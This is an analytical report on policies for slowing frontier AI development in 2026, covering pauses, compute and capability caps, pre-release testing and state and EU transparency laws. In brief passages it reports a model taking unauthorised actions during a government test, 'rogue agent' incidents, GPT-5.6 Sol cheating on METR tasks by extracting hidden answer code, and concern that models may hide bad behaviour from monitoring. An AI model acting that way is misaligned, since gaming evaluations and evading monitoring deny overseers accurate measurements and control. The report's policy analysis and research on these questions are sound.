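Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project want the United States to halt AI research unilaterally as soon as possible, then negotiate a mutual slowdown with China, which is the purpose of the pause. Halting first is partly meant to show China that the United States is serious. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, they would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing.

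The campaign group PauseAI demands a pause that is mutual from the outset. It wants a treaty to stop training of the most powerful general-purpose AI systems until developers know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would pause advanced AI development and outlaw superintelligent systems and systems with certain "precursor" traits. In November, Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. An act of Congress cannot bind developers in China, so the September bill comes closest to the moratorium that Johnson warned about. His objection is much weaker against PauseAI's treaty,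 which would also require Chinese developers to stop.

### Whether any laboratory has slowed down

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development on its own if its safety work fell behind, as Firstpost reported in *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* (2026). That summer it still stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, one of them during a British government test in which its Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) compares this pause with OpenAI's two-week halt.

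Along with the six-week delay in November, Anthropic announced that it was moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, in addition to dozens it had already moved. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

All this evidence comes from the companies' own accounts of what they stopped, and we can't tell from them how much later any capability arrived. The published measurements of progress show no slowdown. OpenAI's pretraining loss and METR's November estimate for Anthropic both suggest an acceleration.

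But such short halts would be hard to detect in these figures. At the recent rate, two weeks of OpenAI's pretraining progress lowers loss by about 0.006, which is hard to see with only a handful of models. OpenAI's halt affected reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss does not measure. METR's estimate for Anthropic is too uncertain to show a delay of a few weeks. The November delay is too recent to have affected any released model.

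The November delay also may not be real. A reader called Archimedes, commenting on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one generation of models and would have used the same chips for the later phases of training anyway. Another reader thought that an employee would expose such a public claim if it were false. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan after the summer halts that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. To settle Archimedes's question, someone outside the company would have to see what Anthropic's chips are doing between November and January. The evaluators it has admitted may be able to check.

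## Caps and other limits on computing power

Unlike a pause, a limit on computing power lets work on stronger models continue with less of one input, so the delay depends on which computing the limit covers and how well researchers can manage without that computing.

Suppose a developer plans to train a model with 5 × 10^26 operations. A compute threshold at 10^26 allows the run but adds duties, such as publishing a safety policy. If the duties add 1% to the cost of the run, the frontier delay is about 3 days when compute grows fourfold a year. A compute cap at 10^26 forbids the run, so the developer can use at most a fifth of the compute it planned, which by the same formula sets it back about 14 months. This delay grows for as long as the cap stays at 10^26.

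A law that caps the computing power used to train a model is easily confused with one that only applies rules to developers above a threshold, because both can contain the same number in the same unit. California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a reader may mistake that figure for a maximum. Some proposals for a treaty to halt AI development add to the confusion by using "threshold" for the amount of computing power above which training would be illegal.

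A threshold can work like a cap. A company just below it may keep its next model small to avoid the duties that apply above it, much as French firms stayed under 50 employees. A threshold also becomes a cap if nobody can meet one of those duties, such as proving that a very capable model is safe.

### A cap on one training run

A cap on the size of a training run has no effect until someone wants to exceed it. If the largest run today takes 2.5 × 10^26 operations and the largest runs grow fourfold a year, a cap at 10^27 changes nothing for a year. After that, developers can improve their pretrained models only through better methods and data.

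Growth in compute and improvements in methods usually combine to give a twelvefold gain each year. The cap stops the growth in compute, leaving only the threefold gain from methods. Since ln(3)/ln(12) is about 0.44, progress continues at 44% of its former speed, and the developer falls almost seven months further behind in each year that the cap binds.

Developers could partly get around a cap on the compute used in a single training run. They could train several specialised models, each just under the cap, and combine them. They could also use one model to write training data for another, or let a finished model work longer on each answer, which uses compute after training instead of during it. Lawmakers could respond by counting linked runs together and including the compute used to produce the data. The more they count, the closer the rule comes to a cap on all research compute.

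### A cap on research compute

A cap on research compute covers experiments as well as the final training run. It can be a fixed number of operations a month or a share of the developer's chips, and it can constrain the developer as soon as it takes effect.

In Gan's model, research speed is proportional to the square root of research compute. If a rule cut the share of a developer's chips used for research on more capable models from 50% to 5%, that research would slow by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. Work that used to take a month would take more than three months.

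The delay depends heavily on the assumption that research speed varies with the square root of compute. More generally, if speed varies with compute raised to the power a, a tenfold cut slows research by a factor of 10^a. The table shows how late a developer would finish work that would have taken 18 months without the cap.

| Exponent a | Slowdown from a tenfold cut | Final delay if total compute stays constant | Final delay if total compute quadruples each year |
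|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.8-fold | 14 months | 9 months |
| 0.5 (Gan's assumption) | 3.2-fold | 39 months | 15 months |
| 0.75 | 5.6-fold | 83 months | 18 months |
| 1 | 10-fold | 162 months | 19 months |

With constant compute, the delay ranges from a little over one year to more than 13. The range is far narrower with growing compute, because the rule limits the share of compute that goes to research, not the amount. If the developer's total compute quadruples each year, then after about 20 months 5% of its chips provide as much compute as 50% did at the start. From then on, the developer has the research compute that it would have had about 20 months earlier without the rule. In a model like Gan's, it can therefore never fall more than about 20 months behind, whatever the exponent.

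If a cap is set as a fixed number of operations, there is no limit to how far a developer can fall behind an unrestricted rival, because the developer's research compute stays fixed while the rival's keeps growing. A legislator who wants to limit that loss would therefore do better to set the cap as a share of the developer's compute, provided that the developer can still pay for new chips.

### Minimum shares for customers and safety research

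The main proposal for limiting the share of compute used to make models more capable sets minimum shares for other uses. A week after AI company employees published the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested that companies devote at least 70% of their compute to running models for outside customers and at least 25% to safety research. This would leave at most 5% for making models more capable.

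The effect depends on how a company already divides its compute. In Gan's full-speed laboratory, the customer minimum alone would raise the customers' share from 45% to 70% and cut capability research's share from 50% to 25%, slowing that research 1.4-fold under the square-root rule. The safety minimum would take another 20 points from capability research and bring the total slowdown to 3.2-fold. Only the safety minimum would slow a company that already used 70% of its chips for customers.

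Some safety research also makes models more capable. The AI Futures Project assumes that the safety work would help capabilities as much as spending another 5% of compute on capability research. In the example, capability research's effective share of compute then falls from 50% to 10%. This slows progress by a factor of 2.2 instead of 3.2, and if total compute quadruples each year, the delay can't exceed about 14 months.

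The group put its two minimums into its own forecasting model, starting from the point at which AI fully automates software engineering. It found that a constant percentage adds most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak. The group considers this a drawback because it thinks the time is worth more later, when the danger is greater and the models can help more with safety research. Starting the minimums earlier mostly delays the automation of software engineering and does less to lengthen the period after it.

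Because the company can keep selling its services, it is more likely than Gan's laboratory under learn-then-replay to keep buying chips. But if demand falls below 70%, it must cut prices or leave chips idle.

Companies could also get around the customer minimum. A company could generate large amounts of training data before the rule takes effect and use them afterwards. It could sell computing time to another firm, which would use the model to produce training data, and then buy the data back. It could also train on records of its customers' conversations. The AI Futures Project would ban the last two practices and have auditors with wide access inside the company check that work counted toward the minimum is really for customers.

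Safety research is harder to police, since a company can call almost any experiment safety research. The group would require companies to publish their code and results, with some exceptions. A company that hid capability research in its safety quota would then pay for all of it and share the benefits with its competitors. However, companies may keep their best methods out of safety experiments, which would make the experiments less useful. The group therefore suggests setting the minimum at about 5% and raising it once the publication rules work.

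Someone still has to decide what counts as capability research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, note that the simplest and most robust definition would count everything an AI company does. They prefer a narrower one that lets companies do safety work and serve customers, but they would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up progress. They would mostly ignore activities that use little compute. This keeps the rule manageable, but the limit wouldn't cover even a researcher's best idea until someone has to test it at scale.

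Nobody can tell whether a 70% minimum would slow a particular company at all without knowing how that company already divides its compute. Companies have begun to publish some of this information. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company divides its compute, and Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor the figures.

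### The nine-month rule

The AI Futures Project also considers a rule that doesn't limit compute. Companies could train new models as before, but they would have to wait at least nine months after a model finished training to use it for AI research. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a much weaker version of this rule.

The delay depends on how much more the newest model speeds up research than the model researchers are allowed to use. Suppose the newest model makes research 1.2 times as fast as it would be without AI, and a model from nine months ago makes it 1.1 times as fast. The rule then slows research by about 8%, a delay of about a month per year. If the newest model makes research three times as fast and the older one makes it 1.5 times as fast, the rule halves the pace, a delay of six months per year.

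OpenAI's figures suggest that even nine months is a long time, since its agents' success rate on tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October 2026. In October, a nine-month rule would have limited OpenAI's researchers to models from January or earlier, which were probably no better than those in use in March. But success on tasks is only a rough guide to the speed of research.

In the AI Futures Project's model, the rule leads to faster progress than the minimum shares while models are relatively weak, and slower progress once they are very capable. The rule also has more effect if AI turns out to speed up AI research dramatically, so people who doubt that this will happen should expect the rule to have little effect.

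To enforce a limit on which models can help with AI research, auditors would have to decide whether a model is doing such research. That is easy when an agent is repairing a training program and harder when it is writing general software that the training team will use. A company might also use its newest model to produce training material for an old one, so the law would have to define whether an old model with new training still counts as old. The group would like to exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop the exemptions if companies abused them.

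The rule would reverse the usual order of access to a model. Customers could use it as soon as it came out, nine months before the company's own researchers could use it to build a successor. The AI Futures Project counts this as an advantage because society would have time to adapt. But unless the American company blocked foreign competitors, they could use the model for AI research during those nine months, when the company itself could not.

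### Whether better methods can replace compute

Limits on compute slow progress less if researchers can make up for a lack of chips with better methods. In 2025 Peter Barnett studied 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two language models whose developers published their methods, and estimated how much compute it took to develop each innovation. About half could have been developed even under a cap of eight H100 chips, a tiny fraction of what a frontier laboratory owns. Barnett concluded that caps alone were unlikely to dramatically slow how fast methods improve.

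But his count weights every innovation equally. Among those that took substantial compute, the amount needed doubled each year, so the half that a cap would have prevented may include the ones that matter most for large models. An idea that works on eight chips may also fail in a frontier training run, and a developer under a strict cap can't test it at that scale.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, are much less optimistic about making progress with less compute. They study METR's time horizon, the length of tasks AI agents can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a person. In their model, investment in compute also produces better methods. They derive that growth in the time horizon must be proportional to growth in compute, since both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025.

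IFP estimates that the horizon for software tasks doubles roughly every seven months. If compute grew twofold a year instead of fourfold, it would double half as often, and the horizon would take 14 months to double. If compute stopped growing, the horizon would eventually stop growing too. By contrast, the earlier calculation for a capped training run assumed that methods would keep improving threefold a year, so progress continued at 44% of its original speed.

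The two results differ mainly in their assumptions about where better methods come from. A cap on a single training run still lets researchers run experiments, so 44% may be about right for a while. A cap on all research compute takes away experiments too, which makes the model of Whitfill and colleagues more relevant. But their model assumes there is no "software-only singularity", in which AI systems keep improving one another without more chips, and they describe their experimental evidence as limited.

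Automated research makes the answer still less certain. AI agents could supply far more research labour than people do, and if labour can replace compute, a cap would slow progress much less. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this in 2025 with data from four AI companies. Using one model, they estimated that labour and compute can replace each other. Using a second, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, they estimated that each is of little use without the other. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), Chan, Padarath and colleagues accept that a shortage of compute could reduce the speed-up from automated research, but still expect some.

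A cap on research compute reduces how many experiments human researchers can run, but not how many researchers there are. Because AI agents run on chips too, a cap also reduces the number of agents when they do the research, unless the law doesn't count the compute they run on.

### Limits on capability

OpenAI has proposed limiting how capable models are instead of how much compute goes into them. On 22 November 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they reached a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want the limits to loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow.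 Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

More efficient methods weaken a cap on compute but not a cap on capability. If a developer finds a method that halves the compute a model needs, it can build a better model under the same compute cap. Under a capability cap, the method only lets it reach the limit sooner and with less compute. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz calls perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, "directionally much better than just compute" because efficiency gains appear to account for much of the recent acceleration.

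A capability cap causes no delay until a developer reaches it, and then it works as a conditional pause. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7. At the rate OpenAI's scores have fallen since February, a developer would pass through that range in about seven weeks, so a cap set there could start to slow developers soon after their models come near it.

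A developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before it starts, but has to predict how capable the model will be, so it may exceed a capability limit by accident. Perplexity scores from different companies are also hard to compare because they are usually averaged over tokens, the pieces into which a model splits text. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models split words into many more tokens than OpenAI's do. If one model treats a word as a single token with a score of 1.2, and another splits it into two tokens whose scores add up to 1.2, the second model's average is only 0.6, although both predict the word equally well. Measuring the score per character would remove this difference, but companies would still have to agree on which text to use.

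Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to OpenAI on 4 December. He called loss "an excellent research tool" and offered to work on shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives his figures. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137 against o3's 149. These differences in capability come from reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although GPT-4.5 was less capable.

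Kaplan's second objection is that a company could adjust its training to make the loss look worse without making the model weaker, at almost no cost. His third is that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of models pursuing goals their developers did not intend. Anthropic has found evidence that faulty practice tasks in reinforcement learning contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that companies could also use the waiting time to find better ways to train models, then improve quickly once the limit rises.

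Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models*, estimated how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. Among open-weight reasoning models with equally good pretraining, scores on Epoch AI's index rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies, a perplexity cap would delay progress by a little under six months for each year it was binding, or by three to eight months across the confidence interval. Ivanov treats this as an upper bound on the slowdown, because companies that could no longer improve their pretraining would work harder on everything else. He is also unsure whether the result applies to closed models.

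Besides loss, Kaplan would track the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. A limit on the finished model's capability would cover the gains from reinforcement learning that a perplexity cap allows. It would also cause a longer delay, since a developer at the limit could not make its models more capable by any method until it met the safety condition.

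## Testing before release

A capability cap works only if someone tests the models, but a government can also require tests without a cap. Pre-deployment testing usually takes weeks, judging by the few cases with published figures. How much this slows frontier progress depends mostly on what the developer is allowed to do with the model during testing.

### Four rules with one name

Developers can refuse voluntary testing. The executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026 directs federal agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government access to advanced models for up to 30 days. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a law firm's summary, quotes a passage in which the order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". A voluntary review can still delay a release.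 Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), another law firm's note, advises developers to consider allowing for the 30 days in their release plans. The public could wait longer than that, because the 30 days come before an early release to "trusted partners".

Mandatory testing with disclosure requires a developer to test a model and report the results, but lets the developer release the model whatever the results are. If the tests must finish before the launch, they can delay it. The developer can shorten the delay by starting tests on unfinished versions of the model or by hiring more testers.

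Release approval is stricter because a model must pass its tests before it can be released. The developer has to fix a dangerous model first, and even a safe model has to wait for the authority's decision, which can take any amount of time unless the law sets a deadline. If three companies submit models on the same day and one qualified team tests them one at a time, taking 30 days each, the last company waits 90 days.

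When a developer tests a new model before internal use, only the staff testing it can use it until the tests are done. The argument for this is that a model able to break into computers might do so from inside the laboratory, even if it is never released. METR noted in its 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5 that some of the main dangers can arise before public release, and that developers would ideally test for them before or during training. Anthropic has a voluntary rule with a similar effect, under which it waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

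### Which of them can slow research

Voluntary testing, mandatory testing and release approval normally affect only a model's release, and work on the next model does not have to wait for that release. The developer does lose revenue and feedback.

Suppose a new model would bring in an extra $1 billion a month for a company that spends $50 billion a year on compute. If the company releases the model a month late, it loses revenue equal to 2% of its yearly compute spending. By the earlier formula, that delays the frontier by about 5 days, unless investors cover the gap. The effect of getting customer feedback a month late is harder to estimate.

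A wait before internal use slows research because researchers must keep using the old model. If research is a times as fast with the old model as without AI, and would be b times as fast with the new one, a wait of w days delays research by w × (1 − a/b) days. The table uses the same two examples as the nine-month rule.

| Wait before internal use | Speed would rise from 1.1 to 1.2 times | Speed would rise from 1.5 to 3 times |
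|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1 day | 7 days |
| 30 days | 2.5 days | 15 days |
| 90 days | 7.5 days | 45 days |

These figures are for a single model. A company that releases four models a year and waits 30 days for each would lose 10 days a year in the milder case and two months in the more severe one.

Researchers rely on models that the public can't yet use. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the company's researchers took up GPT-5.6 while it was still being tested. On average, the model produced more than twice as much text per active researcher each day as GPT-5.5 did at its peak, though OpenAI cautions that heavier use doesn't by itself measure research progress. The strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 57.9% on OpenAI's own index of AI research tasks, compared with 41.7% for GPT-5.5. A month of compulsory tests before internal use would have left those researchers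 with GPT-5.5 for that month.

The rule could cause a longer delay if it also required tests on some of the intermediate versions produced during training. If a developer pauses a 90-day training run three times, for five days of tests each time, the model is finished 15 days late. If training continues during the tests, the model is finished on time, but the developer might train a dangerous model further before the results come in.

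### How long testing takes

METR had access to GPT-5 for four weeks before its release, which is the clearest published figure for an outside evaluation. OpenAI could prepare the product during that time, so the evaluation may have delayed the launch by less than four weeks.

OpenAI gave a vaguer figure for GPT-5.6, reporting in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had spent "multiple weeks" attacking and strengthening its own safeguards. Fortune (2026) added that people would carry out two more weeks of these tests before the launch. The automated tests took over 700,000 hours on A100-equivalent chips, which 10,000 such chips could complete in about 70 hours. OpenAI presumably spent the weeks studying what broke, fixing it and testing again, and more chips would only partly speed up that work.

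Anthropic tested its Fable 5 model in "the weeks leading up to" its launch in June 2026, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat the model's safeguards. Twenty people working full time for four weeks would put in 3,200 hours, so this much testing can fit within a short delay.

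In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards by moving staff from other teams, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). If some of them had been working on the next model, preparing Fable 5 for release slowed that model even though no rule required a wait. Anthropic didn't say how many people it moved or which teams they came from, so outsiders can't estimate the delay.

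These figures all show how long testers worked or had access. No company has published how many days testing alone delayed a finished model's release, which is the figure that matters most for a release rule.

A completed test can also be inconclusive. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on software tasks, but the model often cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimated time horizon was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, over 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours (with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours) when it excluded those attempts. METR did not consider any of these estimates robust. It relied instead on other test scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model could not fully automate AI research.

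OpenAI could have published this result and launched under mandatory testing with disclosure. Release approval with a limit of, say, 100 hours would have required the authority to either rule on a number that METR didn't trust or wait for better tasks. Two more weeks with the same tasks probably wouldn't have helped. The delay from release approval therefore depends on how good the available tests are, as well as how fast the testers work.

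METR also doubts that tests on a finished model can settle whether it has learned to hide bad behaviour from the company's monitoring. Evaluators would need deep access to internal systems to find out. Amodei wants evaluators with employee-like access inside AI companies. They could investigate this, and they could do much of their work while the model is still in training, which would leave less to do before release.

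### The summer of 2026

Trump came close to signing a stricter order. A draft that Politico published on 22 May would have given the government 90 days with each model. He put off signing after objections from the industry, including from Sacks, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reports that Trump said he was concerned such a policy could weaken America's technological lead. The order of 2 June cut the period to 30 days. Agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). The government began restricting models well before then.

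On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for cyber defence. On 12 June the company received an export-control order barring all foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

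The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get around Fable 5's safeguards and make the model identify software flaws. Anthropic replied that weaker models already on the market could find the same flaws, but it still trained a new filter. The filter stops the method in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests than before. On 26 June the government allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after being unavailable for 19 days.

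OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6, which the company and the government considered "on par" with Mythos, according to a source in CP24's *OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 rollout after Trump administration request* (2026). The government asked OpenAI to stagger the launch, which Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, describes as the first such request made in advance. On 26 June OpenAI opened a preview to government-approved organisations, around 20 of them according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. Altman told his staff that the government was "approving access customer by customer". The review that the White House had announced at the start of June was voluntary, but by the end of the month OpenAI faced something close to a requirement for government approval before release.

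The public launch followed on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. ChinaTechNews' *OpenAI set to launch most capable GPT model after delay* (2026) repeats an Axios report that the administration approved the launch after more testing and meetings. The request may have delayed the launch by less than 13 days, because OpenAI used the preview for two weeks of human testing that it had planned to do before launching.

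AI development probably continued during these restrictions, but this is an inference, because neither company has said in its announcements about them whether it kept training new models. The 12 June order concerned access to two finished models. Anthropic said its other models were unaffected and did not report any halt in training. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-5.6 before its public launch, but the company doesn't say whether this was before or during the preview. In September, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since roughly the summer. Both companies also stopped some training that summer after incidents involving their own models, which makes it even harder to find any effect of the government's orders in later results.

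The June order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so on paper it kept some researchers from using the company's best models. Even if every researcher had lost both models for all 19 days, the delay would have been about a day and a half in the milder case and nine and a half days in the more severe one, by the same calculation used for internal testing.

The order's suddenness and lack of explanation mattered as much for customers and sales as its length. Anthropic had tested Fable 5 with the government before launch but lost the right to offer it three days after releasing it. The letter gave no details of the security concern, and Anthropic had no published standard showing what would satisfy officials. A fixed 30-day review would have lasted longer than the 19-day shutdown, but Anthropic could have planned the launch around it, whereas the order took effect immediately.

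Other developers faced the same uncertainty. The Commerce Department had issued the order to Anthropic, while the request to OpenAI came from the White House, and CP24 reports that AI companies were confused about who was in charge. Brad Carson, who leads a political group in favour of AI safety, called the approach "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless". He supports the government's power to recall dangerous models but objects to how officials used it. The weeks lost in June and July were thus partly due to official discretion, and a law with clear tests and deadlines might prevent some of that delay.

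### Anthropic's two proposals

In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that the United States regulate frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Independent testers would check each model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks. OpenAI had published its own proposal eight days earlier. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the main difference is that the evaluator in OpenAI's proposal could not block a release.

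Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) would apply to companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These companies would publish a risk report at least every six months, and an independent evaluator would review it. The framework gives lawmakers several options for stopping a dangerous model. They could let an agency fine the developer, block its further releases until it corrects a violation or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. To prevent abuse of these powers, lawmakers could require the agency to go to court first, or let it act only on listed violations and not on its own assessment of the risk.

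The framework is milder than the comparison with aircraft suggests. An aviation regulator must certify a new design before airlines may carry passengers in it, but the framework contains no general requirement to wait for the agency's consent. A developer that had met its testing and reporting duties could launch whenever it chose. In the terms used here, the framework is mandatory testing with disclosure, plus a power to intervene. It would delay most releases only a little unless evaluators were scarce, and Anthropic admits that a mature system of independent evaluators doesn't exist yet. The framework also makes it a violation to give an evaluator too little time, and a strict interpretation of that rule could create a waiting period.

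In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department, which would then have to persuade a federal court to block the model. No other agency or official could suspend a model. If the bill had been law in June, the order that took Fable 5 off the market would have been much harder to issue.

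Safety advocates objected to parts of Anthropic's draft bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, compares it with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that representatives from both parties introduced in July. He says Anthropic's draft has better provisions on company security and automated AI research. But its evaluators could certify themselves without a licence, and Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. A court asked to block a model would not have to defer to the Commerce Department or the evaluators, and it would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, complains that the draft doesn't tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model on the market.

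Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the company's draft bill as a translation of its June framework that left out some of what it eventually wants. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, rejects this defence, arguing that a bill a company circulates shows what it would settle for. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the section on overriding state laws because, Cimino said, its wording was "not precise enough".

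Opponents of regulation, such as Sacks, dislike release approval for the opposite reason. OpenAI accepted the June preview as a short-term step but argued in its announcement that such a process keeps the best tools from users, companies and cyber defenders. Amodei concedes that regulators often lack the information to judge complicated trade-offs.

As far as speed is concerned, the critics of the leaked bill and the opponents of approval are worried about different drafts. Under Anthropic's bill a model would stay on sale while the government prepared its case, so a safe model would lose almost no time. The complaint that approval holds back good products applies to a regime in which silence from the regulator means no. (Chinese developers face assessments before release too, so an American approval rule would not put the whole of its delay on one side.)

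### Whether drug trials are a fair guide

Amodei also likens AI models to drugs, and says a drug candidate typically takes 7 to 8 years to get through the American or European regulatory process. That is around ninety times as long as the 30-day review. If AI approval took a similar time, the United States would lose its lead, at least in released products, because the delay would be many times longer than the lead.

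Drug trials take years largely because doctors have to recruit patients, treat them and wait to see whether they improve or fall ill, and because later trials depend on the results of earlier ones. Software testers can run thousands of copies of a model at once and repeat an attack within minutes. A drug company must also show that its product works, while the AI proposals cover only whether a model could cause a catastrophe. Amodei thinks drug approval is slow partly because regulators assume that candidate drugs often fail or turn out to be unsafe, and he wants regulators to shorten the process.

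Unlike a drug under trial, an AI model under review can help researchers build its successor, unless the rule covers internal use. But after a few years without sales, a developer could hardly pay for new training runs.

Models also go out of date much sooner than drugs or aircraft. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July 2026, and by November its staff were discussing what had gone into GPT-6.2 Astra. Even a one-year review would have cleared GPT-5.6 for sale long after OpenAI had a better model, so a developer would have little reason to submit such a model.

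The comparison is fairer for dangers that testers can't observe quickly. To find out whether a model helps an amateur with laboratory work, testers may need people to spend weeks in a laboratory, with and without the model. It is harder still to test whether a model will stay honest over months of work as an agent, because a short test may miss behaviour that appears only later. If a law required proof on these points before release, testing could take far longer than the four weeks METR had with GPT-5.

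## Transparency and incident-reporting rules

Transparency rules mostly require documents, which a developer's staff can write while the next model trains, whereas release approval can delay a finished model for weeks. California, New York and Illinois have passed transparency and incident-reporting laws for frontier developers, and the European Union imposes similar duties and some heavier ones.

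### What the laws require

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws). Most of its duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

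A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it judges whether a model could cause a catastrophe, how it reduces the danger, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased models from theft. A catastrophe here means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. When the developer releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report summarising its risk assessments and their results. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally.

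Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer, including for failing to follow its own framework.

New York and Illinois copied most of this. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to a law firm's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed in July with SB 315. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027, but the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) gives developers until 2028 to publish their frameworks. From 2028, they must also hire an independent auditor every year, which neither of the other states requires.

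The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe to keep technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. If a model was trained with more than 10^25 operations, the company must also notify the European Commission, test and secure the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days for these reports, depending on the harm. The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Act's original timetable let the Commission start imposing fines in August 2026.

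| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, framework and audit January 2028 | August 2025, fines August 2026 |
| Compute threshold | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^25 for the heavier duties |
| Revenue threshold for most duties | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million | None |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
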